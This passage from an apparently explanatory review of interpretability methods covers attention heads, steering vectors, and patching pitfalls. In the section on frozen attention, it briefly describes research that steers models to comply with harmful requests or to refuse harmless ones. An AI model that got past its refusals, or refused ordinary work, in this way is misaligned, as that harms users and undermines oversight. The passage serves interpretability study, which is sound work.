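The crossed patch replaces whole outputs, so it cannot show whether the router heads work through attention or content. The earlier test by Zou and colleagues can distinguish the two because it forced these heads to attend to a different candidate. The models then reported that candidate's position in 63% of trials in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 36% in Gemma. They reported the position that contained the vector in 2%, 4% and 28% of trials, respectively.

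The heads now read from a candidate where no vector was inserted, so the position information must already have been available there. The router heads select which position to pass on, much as the decision heads select an option. In Gemma, other components evidently also carry the location, because when the labels were digits in their usual order, the model output the original position more often than the new one (47% against 36%).

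The heads are largely the same as in the persuasion study. Both studies identify head 24 in layer 17 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, heads 29 and 31 in layer 24 of Qwen 3 4B, and head 11 in layer 29 of Gemma 3 12B. Zou and colleagues also include a second head in Gemma. One task concerns facts and the other concerns a hidden change to the model, but both require the model to choose a label from a list, which suggests that these heads select labelled items more generally. The two studies share several authors and much of their method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

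#### What the gate heads respond to

For the gate heads, the researchers removed different parts of the response to the inserted vector, using concepts that the models located well. The table gives the share of trials in which the model still named the right position:

| What they removed | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 69% | 84% |
| Attention-change term of the output | 39% | 68% | 74% |
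| Value-change term of the output | 4% | 54% | 14% |
| Key changes, before the softmax | 32% | 65% | 58% |

The value-change term matters far more than the attention-change term, so the gate heads' effect seems to come mainly from altered content. But the value-change term also includes the product of the two changes. When a changed key makes a gate head attend more to a token whose content has also changed, the value-change term includes much of the resulting effect.

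The last row suggests that this product is large. Removing the key changes from the attention scores cancels much of the redirected attention, including its effect on how heavily the head weights altered values. In Gemma, this causes a 25-point drop, compared with about 10 points for the attention-change term. The gate heads therefore depend both on altered content and on attending to it more.

Whether a model reports a change appears to depend more on the change's direction, and on whether the heads' queries match it, than on its size. For concepts that the models located well, the main key change was only 8% to 22% larger than for concepts they located poorly, but the query matched it 20% to 80% more strongly.

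### Steering with frozen attention

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested how much of a steering vector's effect survives when attention cannot respond to it. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B to refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. One of their vectors was the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They added a multiple of the vector at every token, including those the model generated.

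Freezing all attention scores at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across the three models. A separate analysis of the connections between components was consistent with this result. The most important connections mostly led into values, MLP layers or the final conversion to next-token scores, and almost none led into queries or keys.

This result partly follows from adding the same vector everywhere. Suppose steering adds $c\,u$ at every position, and leave aside normalisation and rotary embeddings. Every key then changes by the same vector, $c\,W_K u$, which shifts the scores of all sources equally, so softmax cancels the shift. Every value changes by $c\,W_V u$, and because the attention weights sum to 1, the head's output becomes

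$$W_O\sum_j \alpha'_j\,(v_j + c\,W_V u) = W_O\sum_j \alpha'_j\,v_j \;+\; c\,W_O W_V u$$

Each head therefore adds $c\,W_O W_V u$ wherever it attends, and freezing the attention cannot remove this term. Cheng and colleagues used a similar decomposition and found recognisable concepts in what the heads add, even where the steering vector itself had no clear meaning.

The vector is also already present at the reading position, so attention does not have to move it there. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to a feature that changes at a single earlier token, where the key changes at only one source and softmax does not cancel the effect.

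#### Steering that does redirect attention

Even uniform steering can redirect attention, because it changes the query, which shifts each source's score by an amount that depends on that source's key. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) finds that query-side steering can move attention away from tokens needed for the task. This happens more often as the steering gets stronger.

The proposed method removes the part of the query change that causes the problem. If $\Delta q$ is perpendicular to the difference between two keys, then $\Delta q\cdot(k_j-k_m)=0$, so both sources' scores shift by the same amount and the ratio of their attention weights doesn't change. The method finds the directions that separate important tokens from the rest, projects them out of the query change, and leaves other parts of the steering in place.

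Wu and colleagues report the clearest case of steering through attention. Between loops of the Ouro model, they applied a learned linear map to the residual stream at each token, which made the model follow longer chains of transfers. This steering raised the number of correct answers to questions about chains of eight transfers from 0 to 251 out of 256.

Copying only the attention weights of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered one led the model to answer 248 of the questions correctly. Copying only the values produced no correct answers, and neither did putting the unsteered attention weights into the steered run. For these questions, the redirected attention of a few heads was necessary and almost sufficient.

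The same test gave a more mixed result in small transformers that Wu and colleagues trained to follow paths through a graph. Using the steered run's attention weights in the unsteered run raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, while using the unsteered run's weights in the steered run lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. Steering must therefore also have affected accuracy by changing something other than the attention weights.

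The contrast with refusal makes sense given the tasks and the interventions. To follow a chain, a model must find the right statement among many similar ones, whereas refusal is a general tendency that need not depend on a particular token. A learned map can also change each token's key differently, which a constant vector cannot do before normalisation. Both interventions are called "steering", but a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

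### When the tests mislead

#### Gradients and saturated attention

A model may have thousands of heads and each prompt may have hundreds of positions, so patching every combination is slow. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, but it can miss the heads whose attention is most concentrated on a few positions.

In the earlier saturation example, raising the second score from 1 to 10 lowers the output from about 1 to 0, but the gradient at the start predicts a fall of only 0.002. A researcher who relied on this estimate would conclude that the second source's key has no effect.

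Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *AtP\** by recomputing the softmax exactly when a query or key changes and using the gradient only for the steps after the softmax. In the example, this would capture the full shift in attention.

To rank connections, Cheng and colleagues used another remedy, integrated gradients, as in ACC++, with ten steps between the unsteered and steered states. In the example, ten steps predict a fall of about 1.2, which is too large but far closer to the actual fall than 0.002. Some error of this kind could still affect their finding that few important connections lead into queries and keys, but the freezing experiment, which does not use gradients, also supports that finding.

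Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, work backwards from a prediction without using gradients or patching. They divide the credit for the prediction among earlier components and label each connection as query, key or value composition. In GPT-2 small, their method recovered the three connections between heads that they checked in the indirect object circuit, and labelled each correctly. The method needs only one run of the model, which makes it useful for deciding what to test. It does not show what would happen if a connection were removed, since self-repair or a parallel path might compensate.

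#### Patching a subspace

Many experiments patch one direction in an activation, but the result can be misleading even when the patch changes the answer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but it has no effect on later layers. Changing the second would change the answer, but it is always 0 in ordinary text.

Patching the direction halfway between the two coordinates from a "Mary" run into a "John" run changes the activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate has moved for the first time, and the answer may switch to "Mary". The patch has only used the ignored coordinate to activate a normally dormant pathway, even though it seems to show where the model stores the name.

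Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe this problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and call the result an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al.*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that some reasonable explanations also meet this definition of an illusion, and they attribute the examples found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated.

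Both sides can accept a practical check of whether the direction also explains how the model behaves without the patch. The option-routing feature does fairly well on this check because the researchers fitted it to the decision heads' ordinary attention scores, not to the answers they wanted to produce. A direction trained only to change the answer would need more checking, because training could find a dormant pathway just as easily as one the model uses.

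#### Looking at attention weights alone

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues against reading an explanation from the attention weights alone, without these interventions. In text classifiers that combined attention with an older type of network, very different attention weights could give nearly the same prediction. The weights were also often poorly correlated with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered.

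Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. Showing that other weights could produce a prediction does not show that the learned weights are arbitrary. They proposed several tests, including one that replaces the learned weights with equal ones to see whether a task needs selective attention.

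Both observations can be true, because the effect of moving attention depends on how much the sources' values differ. The attention weights alone are not enough to determine this effect, but an attention-only patch measures it by applying the patched weights to the actual values.

Attention weights can also mislead about which tokens matter to an influential head. Some early heads in the persuasion study strongly affected the answer but also attended to the options, the instructions and the chat-format markers. The researchers therefore use the share of attention on the persuasive name to describe the heads, not to measure the name's causal effect.
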